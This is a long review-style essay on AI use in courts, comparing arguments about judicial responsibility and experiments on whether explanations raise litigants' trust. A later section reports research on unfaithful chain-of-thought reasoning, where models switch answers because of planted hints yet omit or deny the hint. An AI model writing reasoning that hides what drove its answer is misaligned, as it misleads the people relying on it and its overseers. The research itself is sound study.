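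This view assumes that litigants will get enough errors corrected to make up for a simple系统's lower accuracy. Suppose a complex system leads to 5 wrong rulings in every 100, and nobody can detect them, while a simple one leads to 7. The simple system would leave fewer wrong rulings only if litigants got more than 2 of the 7 corrected. In some fields, simple models may be no less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they can predict reoffending as well as complex ones. But there is no simple substitute for a large language model that summarises a file or drafts reasons, and Metikoš and van Domselaar acknowledge that insisting on readable models could keep such systems out of legal proceedings altogether. That would be a drastic result in England and Wales, where judges already have Copilot.

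Critics of rights to explanation object that most litigants and their lawyers are not computer scientists, so they could do little with even a perfect explanation. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale (2017) called this the transparency fallacy. Metikoš and van Domselaar respond that courts should help litigants use explanations and think harder about where they introduce AI. Someone disputing a benefits decision usually can't hire experts, unlike a large company accused of fraud.

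The strength of the objection depends on the type of error. A tenant who learns that the software counted a gas bill as unpaid can produce the receipt without any technical training. But if the software systematically undervalues tenants' evidence, a tenant with a single explanation has almost no chance of noticing, because the pattern only appears across many cases. Individual explanations seem well suited to the first kind of error but badly suited to the second, which needs audits by someone with access to the whole system.

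### Judging as a human responsibility

Harry Meliniotis, who writes about construction disputes, makes the argument from responsibility in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026). He expects AI to become more accurate than many human decision-makers, and thinks that objections based on its current mistakes will not last. But he argues that when the state uses force to carry out a decision about people's rights, a human being must be the author of the decision, able to own it as their judgment and answer for it, and a court must be able to supervise the process.

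Answering for a decision means putting one's name to the reasons, taking criticism and doing better next time. It does not mean paying damages, from which judges are generally immune. Meliniotis again draws on Dworkin, for the idea that a judge must be able to say in good faith that a ruling is their best view of what justice requires. A program can produce those words, but not in good faith, because it cannot mean them.

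Most of the article concerns private disputes that an AI decides alone, which nobody proposes for the rulings in the Dublin study. But Meliniotis regards AI assistance as the greater threat, because it is harder to notice. A decision-maker with hundreds of pages to read and little time may ask an AI for a summary. The summary determines which events look central and how each side's case sounds, and those first impressions are hard to dislodge. After many cases the decision-maker gets out of the habit of working through the papers alone, and goes from writing decisions to editing them, and eventually to just publishing them. On this argument an explanation comes too late, because showing the loser how the software summarised the file doesn't make up for the independent reading that the judge never did.

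Meliniotis would therefore allow AI to do clerical work and, at most, to help word a conclusion that the decision-maker has already reached. Under this approach, AI should not summarise submissions, identify the issues, weigh evidence or supply the substance of the reasons. This would rule out the English tax tribunal judge's use of Copilot, and also the Shenzhen system, which drafts after the judge has decided but supplies the arguments. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, also says AI should never displace the human role of judging, but he considers it valuable for summarising large volumes of material, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

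People usually answer these concerns by saying that human judges are biased and inscrutable too. In *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, Peluso Lopes (2025) accepts that judges are biased but denies that this makes AI no worse. People who must give reasons often adjust their thinking to fit the reasons they are prepared to defend, and AI systems lack this discipline. Software also repeats its errors on a large scale. Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 900 people who ran its branches, relying on faulty data from its Horizon accounting system.

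Third, Peluso Lopes considers judges who use AI as an aid. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for further evidence. Heavy workloads, which judges have, make it worse, even among people who do not particularly trust the machine. It also interacts with prejudice. In one study of bail, judges were more likely to override the algorithm in favour of stricter conditions when the defendant was Black. Kelly Hannah-Moffat interviewed more than a hundred Canadian legal practitioners, who routinely admitted that risk tools were unreliable but preferred them because they reduced the risk of blame. If Meliniotis is right that someone must answer for a ruling, her findings are evidence that AI can weaken responsibility while a human remains formally in charge. Peluso Lopes thinks that whether courts should use AI depends on the system and its purpose.

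In *Machine learning in bail decisions and judges' trustworthiness* (2023), the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel defends judicial AI using the same relational theory that others use to criticise it. Morin-Martel borrows Karen Jones's definition of trustworthiness, which requires a person to be competent at the task and to treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a strong reason to do it. A judge who makes worse decisions than necessary falls short on competence, however kind they are.

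The evidence about competence comes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), who used records of 758,027 bail decisions in New York City. They trained an algorithm on some of the cases and compared it with judges on 203,338 others. They estimated that the algorithm could have reduced crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while detaining the same share of defendants, or detained 18.5% to 41.9% fewer defendants without increasing crime. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. The comparison has unavoidable gaps because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

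Morin-Martel proposes a system that alerts the judge only when the judge is about to release someone it rates as very high risk or detain someone it rates as very low risk. The judge could ignore the alert, much as a driver can ignore a lane warning. Judges already rely on DNA analysis and expert witnesses they do not fully understand, and on Jones's account, admitting that they need help with statistics is a sign of trustworthiness. Where accuracy and transparency conflict, Morin-Martel would choose accuracy, partly because 63.4% of people in one survey preferred a more accurate opaque algorithm to a less accurate transparent one. Metikoš and van Domselaar also start from relational theory but make the opposite choice.

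This is a serious answer to the claim that AI necessarily makes judges worse at their job, but it does not extend easily to other rulings. A defendant on bail either comes back to court or doesn't, so officials can check the system's predictions for people whom judges released. No later event shows whether the tenant deserved the deposit. Even for bail, the benefit depends on judges heeding the warnings, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override the existing tools. That finding also suggests that judges are less passive than Meliniotis fears, at least with risk scores. Morin-Martel leaves the question of respect open. A judge who gives less weight to a persuasive defendant because of a statistic may seem disrespectful, but the statistic may also correct a judge's prejudice against the defendant.

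Meliniotis answers the argument that human minds are opaque too. He says human bias is spread across many people, each of whom must disclose conflicts of interest and can be challenged and corrected, whereas an AI system may apply one hidden set of preferences everywhere. A judge who reasons badly can also be questioned as someone who has failed at an office they hold. This reply works well against a machine that decides alone, but less well against AI-assisted rulings, where a judge still signs and can answer questions. In those cases, the argument depends on whether the judge actually made the judgment they signed.

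Lawyers have faced a similar problem with human assistants. In 1999 Dario Milo, then a trainee lawyer in South Africa, wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award, and the losing party objected that the arbitrator had delegated the decision. Milo (2026) recounts in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed, expressly or by implication, to substantial help of this kind. Milo had worked from the arbitrator's views and under his direction, and the arbitrator then revised the draft substantially. So someone can be the author of a decision without writing the first draft. But the arbitrator had formed his views before Milo began, the order Meliniotis insists on, and people who go to court have not usually agreed to such help.

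### Where the views part

Suppose the software recommended against the tenant because of their postcode, but the court's friendly explanation attributes this to the missing photographs. The judge had read the whole file before seeing the recommendation and would have ruled the same way without it. The ruling is correct, and the tenant pays the costs without complaint. A researcher who measured perceived fairness and compliance would record a success. Metikoš and van Domselaar would object that the tenant had no chance to complain about the postcode, and that the postcode may decide the next tenant's case. Meliniotis could accept the ruling as the judge's own, but would worry about what happens when the judge is busier and reads the recommendation first.

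Some of this disagreement is about facts. If losing parties could usually tell a faithful explanation from a comforting one, explanations meant to show respect would be much harder to abuse. The transparency fallacy is a much weaker objection if explanations help ordinary litigants find real errors. If litigants almost never find any, a right to challenge AI needs other support, such as independent audits. The disagreement also depends on whether judges who see a summary or recommendation first still reach their own conclusions, and on how much accuracy courts would lose by using models that people can read.

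Evidence on these points would not settle every disagreement. People who agree that a false explanation did not change the result can still disagree about whether it wronged the tenant. They can also agree on what explanations cost but disagree about whether a court may save money by withholding them from people with small claims. And if a judge had merely approved the software's recommendation, and it was right, the decision would meet Dworkin's test of a correct outcome, but Meliniotis would say that the tenant had still not had a judge.

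## Whether explanations raise trust in other experiments

Other experiments support only part of the Dublin result. People who get an explanation of an automated decision usually feel better informed, but it is much less certain that they trust the decision more or think it fairer. The gains that other researchers have found are much smaller than those in Dublin.

Most experiments on AI in court compare human judges with machines and do not test explanations. They still give a rough estimate of the distrust that explanations are supposed to reduce, a figure missing from the Dublin press release.

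### How much trust AI costs a court

Yalcin and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,822 Americans, who imagined that they and their partner had agreed to divorce. Some read that an experienced local judge would handle the case, and others that a fully automated AI system would. They rated the judge on a nine-point scale that combined trustworthiness, fairness, lack of bias and predictability. The human judge averaged 6.64 and the AI 5.71 in the first experiment, and 6.58 and 5.65 in the second. The gap in both was 0.93, about half a standard deviation.

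Willingness to take the case to court fell further, by about one standard deviation in the first experiment, from 8.4 to 5.6 on an eleven-point scale. Participants expected the AI to be faster and cheaper but still preferred the human. They trusted the AI even less when the case had emotional complications, such as a partner's mental health problems. Technical complications, such as a mortgage and an inheritance, did not have that effect.

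The participants gave these ratings before any ruling, and even the AI scored above the midpoint of 5. In Dublin, people who had lost before a human judge and received no explanation rated their cognitive trust in the process at 2.82 out of 7, well below the midpoint. The comparison is loose because the countries, cases and questions differ, but it suggests that much of the distrust in Dublin came from losing, or from losing without being given reasons, rather than from the AI.

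A judge who uses AI only as an aid seems to lose less trust than one who relies on it entirely. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, asked 1,800 Americans, a third of them Black, a third Hispanic and a third White, about a judge deciding on bail or a sentence. Procedural justice scores averaged 3.44 out of 5 when the judge relied on expertise alone, 3.35 with expertise and an AI tool, and 3.21 with the tool alone. Legitimacy scores averaged 3.32, 3.24 and 3.14. Compared with expertise alone, scores were about 0.2 standard deviations lower when the judge used AI as an aid and about 0.4 lower when the judge relied on it entirely.

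Participants also chose words from a list that included "honesty" and "biased" to describe what they had read. The researchers added a point for each positive word and subtracted one for each negative word. The judge who used AI as an aid averaged 5.59, much closer to the unaided judge (7.20) than to the judge who relied on the tool alone (1.41).

The procedural justice scores probably understate how people felt about the judge in the story. Only one of the four questions was about that judge's decision. The other three were about judges in general, and a short story is unlikely to change many people's views of them.

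The evidence on race is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, Black participants saw AI-augmented decisions as fairer than White and Hispanic participants did. In the detailed results, Black participants gave judges slightly higher scores overall, whether or not the judge used AI. The effect of AI did not differ significantly between the groups on legitimacy, procedural justice or choice of words, although procedural justice scores did depend on the combination of race, the use of AI and the type of decision.

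Fine and colleagues also found that participants who thought judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves, and that this link was stronger among Black participants than White ones. This is only a correlation, but if that belief does increase trust, a court could raise trust by telling people that its judges have confidence in the software, without explaining how it works.

British participants may react more strongly than Americans to a judge's use of AI. In the tribunal research by Tomlinson and colleagues, far fewer people thought the process was fair when the judge used AI, even just to summarise documents. The researchers asked about the procedure in the story, which may be one reason the difference was so much larger than in the American experiment. If the Dublin participants felt the same way, an explanation would have had to overcome a lot of distrust.

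### Interpretable decisions by human and AI judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested something close to an explanation, with both human and AI judges. They collected their data in September 2020 and March 2021, before ChatGPT made this kind of software familiar.

In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans each read one of three stories about a man called John Smith, who loses in all three. He is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, is denied bail on a drugs charge, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

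In the interpretable version, participants read that the reasoning was rigorous and easy to understand, and that it followed a flowchart, so John or anyone else could work out how much each factor had mattered. In the other version, they read that the reasoning was equally rigorous but too complex to describe in simple terms. No participants saw the flowchart or learned which factor had counted against John. The experiment therefore tested whether people value knowing that an explanation is possible, which is less than participants in the Dublin study were given.

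Interpretability and a hearing each raised ratings of procedural fairness by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in both experiments. Replacing the human with an algorithm lowered them by 0.47 points in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second.

The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 in the larger experiment. The effect of interpretability was therefore about 0.16 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. If answers in the Dublin study had the same spread, its gain of 1.40 in cognitive trust would be nearly 0.8 standard deviations.

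Careless reading does not explain the difference. About 87% of participants in the larger experiment correctly recalled whether the decision was interpretable. If the 13% who got it wrong were guessing, a similar number probably guessed right, so roughly a quarter of participants had missed this detail. The effect among everyone else would then be about 0.4 points, still less than a third of the Dublin gain.

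Chen and colleagues write that interpretability reduces the fairness gap between human and AI judges. In their bail experiment, this is true only when an interpretable algorithm is compared with a human judge who is not interpretable. Interpretability added 0.34 points for the human judge and 0.26 for the algorithm, so the gap was 0.54 points when neither was interpretable and 0.62 when both were. That change of 0.08 could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a widening of 0.28 to a narrowing of 0.12.

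In a different comparison, which they call algorithmic offsetting, the researchers set an AI judge who holds a hearing and gives an interpretable decision against a human judge who does neither, and found no significant difference in perceived fairness. The separate effects suggest the same result, since a hearing and interpretability together add about 0.58 points, about as much as using an algorithm takes away. But a court can close the gap this way only if it gives people who appear before an AI judge something it denies to people who appear before a human. If it treats both groups equally well, both will think the process fairer and the gap will remain.

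The researchers also used mediation analysis to find out why people thought the algorithm was less fair. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective for 12%, and whether John felt he had a voice for only 2%. The Dublin study found that respect was the main driver, but that analysis was about why an explanation helps rather than why people think an algorithm is less fair. Chen and colleagues did not ask about respect, and they acknowledge that their analysis rests on a strong assumption that nobody can check from the data.

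Still, if people object to AI mainly because they think it is careless or inaccurate, an explanation could help by making the court look thorough. That would fit the Dublin study, where cognitive trust rose more than affective trust.

### Loans, shifts and garden plots

In studies outside the courts, researchers have given people fuller explanations, often of loan decisions. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) varied how much they told people about an automated loan decision. People could be told which factors the system used, how important each was, and what would have changed the result. The amount of information affected what the researchers call informational fairness, meaning whether people think they have received an adequate account of the process and its result. People who rated this higher also tended to trust the system more, but this is again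 a correlation. People inclined to trust a bank may also be easily satisfied with what it tells them.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues at Delft University of Technology built on this work in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They point out two earlier findings that matter for courts. A bare list of the factors made people feel no better informed than no information. Fuller explanations made them feel better informed, but also led them to question how the system used the factors.

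In the Delft experiment, 267 people read that a bank had refused someone called Kim a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. Everyone knew what information the bank had asked for, such as income and credit score. Half also received an outcome explanation, which covered how much each item had counted and what would have led the bank to approve the loan.

The researchers did not measure trust, but the explanation raised informational fairness by about 1.1 standard deviations, a very large effect. Exploratory analyses suggested only a partial effect on procedural fairness, mainly because people who read the explanation thought the process was more consistent. So an explanation can leave people much better informed while improving their view of the process much less. People's view of the decision's overall fairness depended much more on procedural fairness (a coefficient of 0.87) than on informational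 fairness (0.27).

People rated the process as fairer when Kim could contest the decision, either by submitting new information or asking a different person to review it. This held whether or not they had read an explanation, so explanations and the right to contest seem to meet different needs. The right to contest did not fully satisfy people, as their average rating of whether Kim had a voice in the process was still negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, it was −1.84 without a right to contest, −0.81 with the chance to add information and −0.65 with a new reviewer.

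Some participants also read that a bank employee would check the system's low-confidence decisions. This made no difference to ratings of procedural fairness, and the data favoured no effect over an effect by about seven to one. In an exploratory analysis, people who read about the employee thought the process slightly less consistent and more open to bias. Mentioning human review may also fail to reassure people in court, although a judge who decides every case is different from a bank employee who checks only doubtful ones.

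The clearest evidence against the Dublin result comes from the German experiment that Pfeuffer worked on. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, told each of 929 people that they were in a group of 40 testing an AI system that would allocate tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. For each of the four, participants answered three questions about their preferences and circumstances, waited while the system appeared to work, and learned whether they had got what they wanted. The researchers arranged for everyone to succeed twice and fail twice.

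Before each result, a third of the participants saw a blank screen. Another third read a short list of the factors the AI had considered. The rest got a technical account, with a description of the algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of what other people had asked for. The researchers expected the short list to work best because they thought people want some information but not too much.

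Neither explanation affected trust, fairness, acceptance or willingness to use the system. The researchers tested this with Bayes factors, which compare how well models with and without an effect fit the data. They had decided in advance to treat a value below 0.2 as conclusive evidence against an effect, and every value for transparency was 0.003 or lower.

Getting the preferred result, by contrast, raised trust by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the perceived fairness of the process by 0.83 and the perceived fairness of the result by 1.44, even though people had learned nothing new about the process.

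The Bayes factors may make the case against explanations look stronger than it is. Their size depends on how large an effect the researchers considered plausible beforehand, and very broad assumptions, such as the software's default settings that Esch and colleagues used, favour the conclusion that there is no effect. Esch and colleagues could therefore have missed a small benefit, but not one as large as the Dublin study found. Adjusted for the length of the scale, the Dublin gain in cognitive trust would be about 0.93 points out of 5 in the German experiment, more than trust rose there when people got what they wanted.

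### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what people already knew and in what the explanation added.

| Experiment | What people knew without an explanation | What the explanation added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | Not stated in the press release | How the AI works, or how it reached its recommendation | Cognitive trust up 1.40 points out of 7 |
| Chen and colleagues | The reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe simply | It followed a flowchart that anyone could retrace | Procedural fairness up 0.3 points out of 7 |
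| Yurrita and colleagues | What information the bank had asked for | How much each item counted and what would have changed the result | Much better informed, with only a partial effect on procedural fairness |
| Esch and colleagues | The answers they had just given | A list of factors, or a technical account | No change in trust or fairness |

Esch and colleagues found that explanations did no more for people who had missed out than for people who had got their wish. This is evidence against the view, which they had shared, that explanations matter mainly to people who lose because winners have little reason to care how the system works. Chen and colleagues and the Delft researchers studied only unfavourable decisions, and their results still differ from those of the Dublin study. However, the German participants did not lose much. They got a different garden plot or shift from the one they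 wanted, and they knew that nothing would really happen to them.

Higher stakes might make people read an explanation more carefully. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, interpretability added 0.25 points for the camera refund, 0.35 for bail and 0.43 for the manslaughter sentence. The gains rose with the stakes, but the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance, and even the largest gain is less than a third of the Dublin gain. In the Delft experiment, the explanation made people feel better informed by about the same amount whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

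The details of the case may matter more than the stakes. People rated the refund decision about a point less fair than the bail and sentencing decisions, a difference at least three times as large as the effect of interpretability. Perhaps they thought John was right about the camera. If the Dublin participants read about a case in which the loser seemed to deserve to win, they would have started with low trust, leaving more room for it to rise.

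Each participant in the American, Delft and German experiments saw only one level of explanation, and the Dublin release also describes separate groups. So although seeing several conditions usually makes people more sensitive to the differences between them, this cannot explain why the Dublin study found more than the others. The German participants each went through four decisions, with the same kind of explanation every time but varying results. They could directly compare winning with losing, but not more information with less. They may have stopped reading the explanations by the third or fourth decision.

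Earlier work offers some support for this. According to Yurrita and colleagues, Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) found that when people saw the same style of explanation repeatedly, differences between the scenarios obscured the effect of the explanation. Esch and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could test this by looking only at the first decision each participant saw. About 460 people probably lost in that decision, or roughly 155 for each level of explanation, which is enough to detect an effect half the size of the one in the Dublin study. If explanations helped in the first decision but not in later ones, repetition is part of the answer.

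The content of the German explanations is a more likely reason that they had no effect. The short version for allocating tasks at work listed the participant's preferred task, experience and qualifications, and preferred way of working, which the AI had weighed against the available positions. Participants had answered questions about these a few minutes earlier, so they learned almost nothing except that the AI had used their answers, as they presumably expected. Schoeffer and colleagues also found in their loan research that only listing the factors had no effect. The technical version contained more information, but its diagram of a neural network did not show why someone had not received a garden plot. Esch and colleagues acknowledge that they explained how the system decided but not why it reached a particular result.

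To choose their text, the Delft researchers showed 58 people five kinds of explanation for a refused home loan and asked which they preferred. The most popular kind, with 43% of the votes, gave both the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval. No other kind got more than 16%. People may respond to explanations that are useful to them.

That would explain why Dublin's outcome explanation worked, but not why its process explanation reduced the intention to appeal almost as much. A general account of how the AI works seems much closer to the German texts, which had no effect. This is the sharpest conflict between Dublin and the other experiments. Respect could explain the difference if people valued a court's effort to explain more than the content, but then it is odd that the German participants did not value the effort too. They may expect less courtesy from software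 that allocates garden plots than from a court.

A simpler answer is that the two comparison groups knew different amounts. Chen and colleagues told everyone, including people who read that nobody could describe the reasoning simply, that the decision-maker was highly accurate and the reasoning rigorous. Interpretability could add little to that reassurance. In Dublin, the third group may have learned only that they had lost and that the judge had used AI. Any sensible text would then have filled a large gap in what they knew, and the Dublin result may partly measure how much people dislike getting no explanation.

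This would also explain why a process explanation and an outcome explanation had such similar effects, since in both cases the court is no longer silent. The finding would still be useful to a court that now says nothing, which could gain a good deal of trust by saying something. But a court that already gives full reasons and mentions its use of AI should expect a much smaller gain from a detailed explanation, perhaps closer to the 0.3 points that Chen and colleagues found.

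Finally, the researchers asked different questions. The Delft explanation had a very large effect on whether people felt informed but only a partial effect on whether they thought the procedure fair. The Dublin questions about cognitive trust may have been closer to asking whether people felt informed. Someone can agree that they understand how the court reached its decision without coming to think the court competent. The wording of the Dublin questions would help to settle this. The difference in questions cannot explain the German result, though, because Esch and colleagues asked directly about trust and still found no effect.

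### The comparison that would decide

The best way to choose between these explanations is to vary what people know before they read about the AI. Everyone in the experiment would lose the same case before a human judge who had used AI. Half would be told only that. The other half would also get the judge's own reasons, a list of the documents the AI had read, and a sentence about how often its recommendations are right. Only some people in each half would then get the Dublin outcome explanation.

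If the explanation itself produces trust, it should add about 1.4 points both for people who knew almost nothing and for people who already had the judge's reasons and the basic facts about the AI. If it works mainly by telling something to people who had been told almost nothing, it should still add about 1.4 points for the first group but much less, perhaps 0.3, for the second.

The experiment would need only about 84 people in each of the four groups, or fewer than 350 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that big between the two halves. This assumes a standard deviation of 1.8, as in the American bail experiment. Detecting a difference of half a point would take about 400 people in each group.

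Two more groups could receive the process explanation, one in each half. The German results suggest that it would add little for people who already knew the basics. If it still raised their trust by a point or more, the argument that respect raises trust would be much stronger, because those people would have learned little new about their own case.

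## Whether explanations describe what the AI did and help people notice errors

An explanation can raise trust without describing what the AI did, or describe it accurately without helping anyone judge whether the AI was right. Suppose a court tells the tenant that the software recommended against them because they had no photographs of the flat. The explanation is faithful if the missing photographs caused the recommendation. It helps people notice errors if it makes the tenant or the judge more likely to reject bad recommendations but no more likely to reject good ones. The Dublin researchers measured trust and intention to appeal, and neither shows whether an explanation is faithful or helps people notice errors.

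### Explaining a risk score

Faithfulness is easiest to achieve with the simple formulas behind many risk scores. Imagine a bail tool that adds 2 points for each court date a defendant has missed and 1 point for a pending charge. A defendant with two missed dates and a pending charge scores 5. If defendants have missed 0.5 dates on average and 40% have a pending charge, the average score is 1.4, so this defendant is 3.6 points above it. Each factor contributes its weight multiplied by the defendant's distance from the average:

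missed dates: 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 3.0

pending charge: 1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6

The contributions add up to exactly 3.6, and nothing else went into the score, so the explanation is completely faithful. It would also help the defendant catch some mistakes, such as a missed date that belongs to someone with the same name.

But the explanation would look just as good if the tool were useless. The calculation uses the weights, the defendant's record and the averages, but not whether people with such records fail to appear. SHAP, a popular method for explaining more complex models, similarly divides a prediction among the factors and has the same limit. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), three researchers in Germany have shown that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, reveal whether a decision was wrong. To judge whether it was, a defendant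 would also need to know how often the tool is right about people with the same score.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A large language model has no short list of weights to disclose. If someone asks for its reasons, it generates them the same way it generates any other text. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, but this may not be a record of how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the information in the question shapes the written reasoning, which then determines the answer. The reasoning is unfaithful if something in the question affects the answer directly and the written reasoning leaves it out.

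Researchers look for such shortcuts by planting hints. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found this happens frequently. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models even wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although their answers depended on it.

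The problem varies a great deal between models. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Young's tests of 12 models in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. The exact percentages deserve some caution because they depend on the method of measurement, as the title of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) indicates. Written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. A model may need it for a long calculation of the interest on a debt, but perhaps not for a yes-or-no recommendation on a short file.

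A judge's provisional view can act as a hint to the AI. The Shenzhen system drafts reasons after the judge has made an initial decision, so its draft cannot be a record of how the judge reached it. A judge using a general-purpose assistant could create the same problem by asking it why a tenant should lose.

*Position* (2026) describes a test that courts could use. Researchers change the factor that the written reasoning called decisive and check whether the answer changes accordingly. In the tenant's case, the court would add photographs to the file and run the software again several times, because its answers can vary. If the recommendation stayed the same, the missing photographs were not decisive. If it changed, they mattered, but the tenant's postcode might have mattered too.

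### Faithful passages that a lawyer could not use

An explanation can do well on tests of faithfulness and still make no sense to a lawyer. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. Its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.77 out of 1. They then used two methods to extract the passages behind each prediction. MaRC searches for a short set of passages that preserves the prediction when the rest of the text is hidden. ISR tries several ways of scoring the words and picks the passages that change the prediction most when hidden.

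The researchers checked faithfulness in two ways. If the passages drove the prediction, the model's confidence should stay high when it gets only those passages and fall when it gets only the rest of the text. Higher scores are better on both checks.

| Method | Confidence kept with the passages alone | Confidence lost without them | Cases where the passages failed both of the legal expert's tests |
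|---|---|---|---|
| Random scoring | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not assessed |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC did much better than random scoring, while ISR did better than random on only one check. But ISR did better than MaRC in a further test, where the researchers removed the important words and retrained the model, so different measures of faithfulness rank the two differently.

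Despite the paper's title, a single legal expert assessed the passages from ten cases. The expert saw only the passages and judged whether they supported finding a violation and whether they were enough to reach that finding. Most failed both tests. Many were fragments, such as dates, section numbers and nouns without verbs. Another expert selected passages from the same cases by hand, mostly choosing whole paragraphs, but used less text in total than MaRC.

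Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from a lawyer's. They may be right, but a fragment like "stated that, based" is hardly a reason, so the expert may have been judging the extraction methods more than the model. Either way, a losing party could not use the passages. A language model could turn them into a readable paragraph, but someone would then have to check whether the paragraph still described the prediction.

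The same paper describes an error that no explanation of a single case would reveal. In an earlier dataset that researchers used to train such models, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation" belonged in that category. Most of the others were applications that the court had found inadmissible, so it had never decided whether there was a violation.

### Noticing when the AI is wrong

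In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people correct an AI's mistakes. In one study, 100 students each solved ten picture puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. One group worked alone. The other four groups saw an AI's answer, which was wrong for four of the ten puzzles. Of these four groups, one also saw a written explanation, another saw a heatmap of the parts of the picture that mattered, and a third saw the probability that the AI gave to each possible answer.

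Students who read the fluent written explanations rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for those who saw probabilities. Each group had 20 people.

The first version of the paper, titled "The Persuasion Paradox", warned that fluent explanations increase people's confidence in AI and reliance on it, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In August 2026 the researchers posted a revision with a more neutral title. The revision reports that the differences in error correction between the four groups with AI help were not statistically significant (p = .055). If the type of help made no difference, gaps at least this large would still appear in about one study in 18.

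The groups were too small to show whether the explanations did harm. A bigger problem is that the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, while the probabilities came from a network trained on this type of puzzle. The two groups therefore saw different wrong answers, and one set may have been easier to spot.

In a smaller study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

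Explanations worked much better in the third study, where 80 students answered verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. Students who read the AI's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. They were the only group to score higher than the AI, which got 60%. They also corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 35.0% for students who saw probabilities and 27.5% for those who saw only the answer.

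The finding on accuracy is solid, but the one on corrections is less certain. The paper reports p < .001 for corrections, with exactly the same test statistic as for accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. The percentages correspond to 38, 29, 28 and 22 corrections out of 80 in each group, and a simple test that treats every answer as independent gives a p-value of about .07.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can compare a verbal explanation directly with a verbal question, but have to translate the question into shapes before comparing it with a picture. They acknowledge that the studies also used different AI models, so this is only one possible reason. If this reason is right, an explanation will help the tenant most when it refers to something they can look up, such as the bill that the software counted as unpaid.

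The students decided the answers themselves, so they were more like judges than losing parties. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues studied a task even closer to reading a risk score alongside a file. They asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using CVs and an AI's suitability scores, three of which were 40% too low. People departed from the wrong scores, but less so if they had also received explanations. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate. An explanation written for the losing party could therefore make a wrong recommendation seem better founded to a judge who reads it first.

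Trust may also discourage checking. In an experiment on AI fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who relied on the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to trust it more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This is a correlation, and distrust may have led people to the evidence. If so, a court that raises trust also removes one reason for people to check what the AI claims.

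### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researcher had only five pages, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was that the researcher had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a photocopier. The empty reason stopped working when the researcher had twenty pages. Losing a court case is more serious than waiting for a photocopier, so empty explanations may not work on people who lose in court either.

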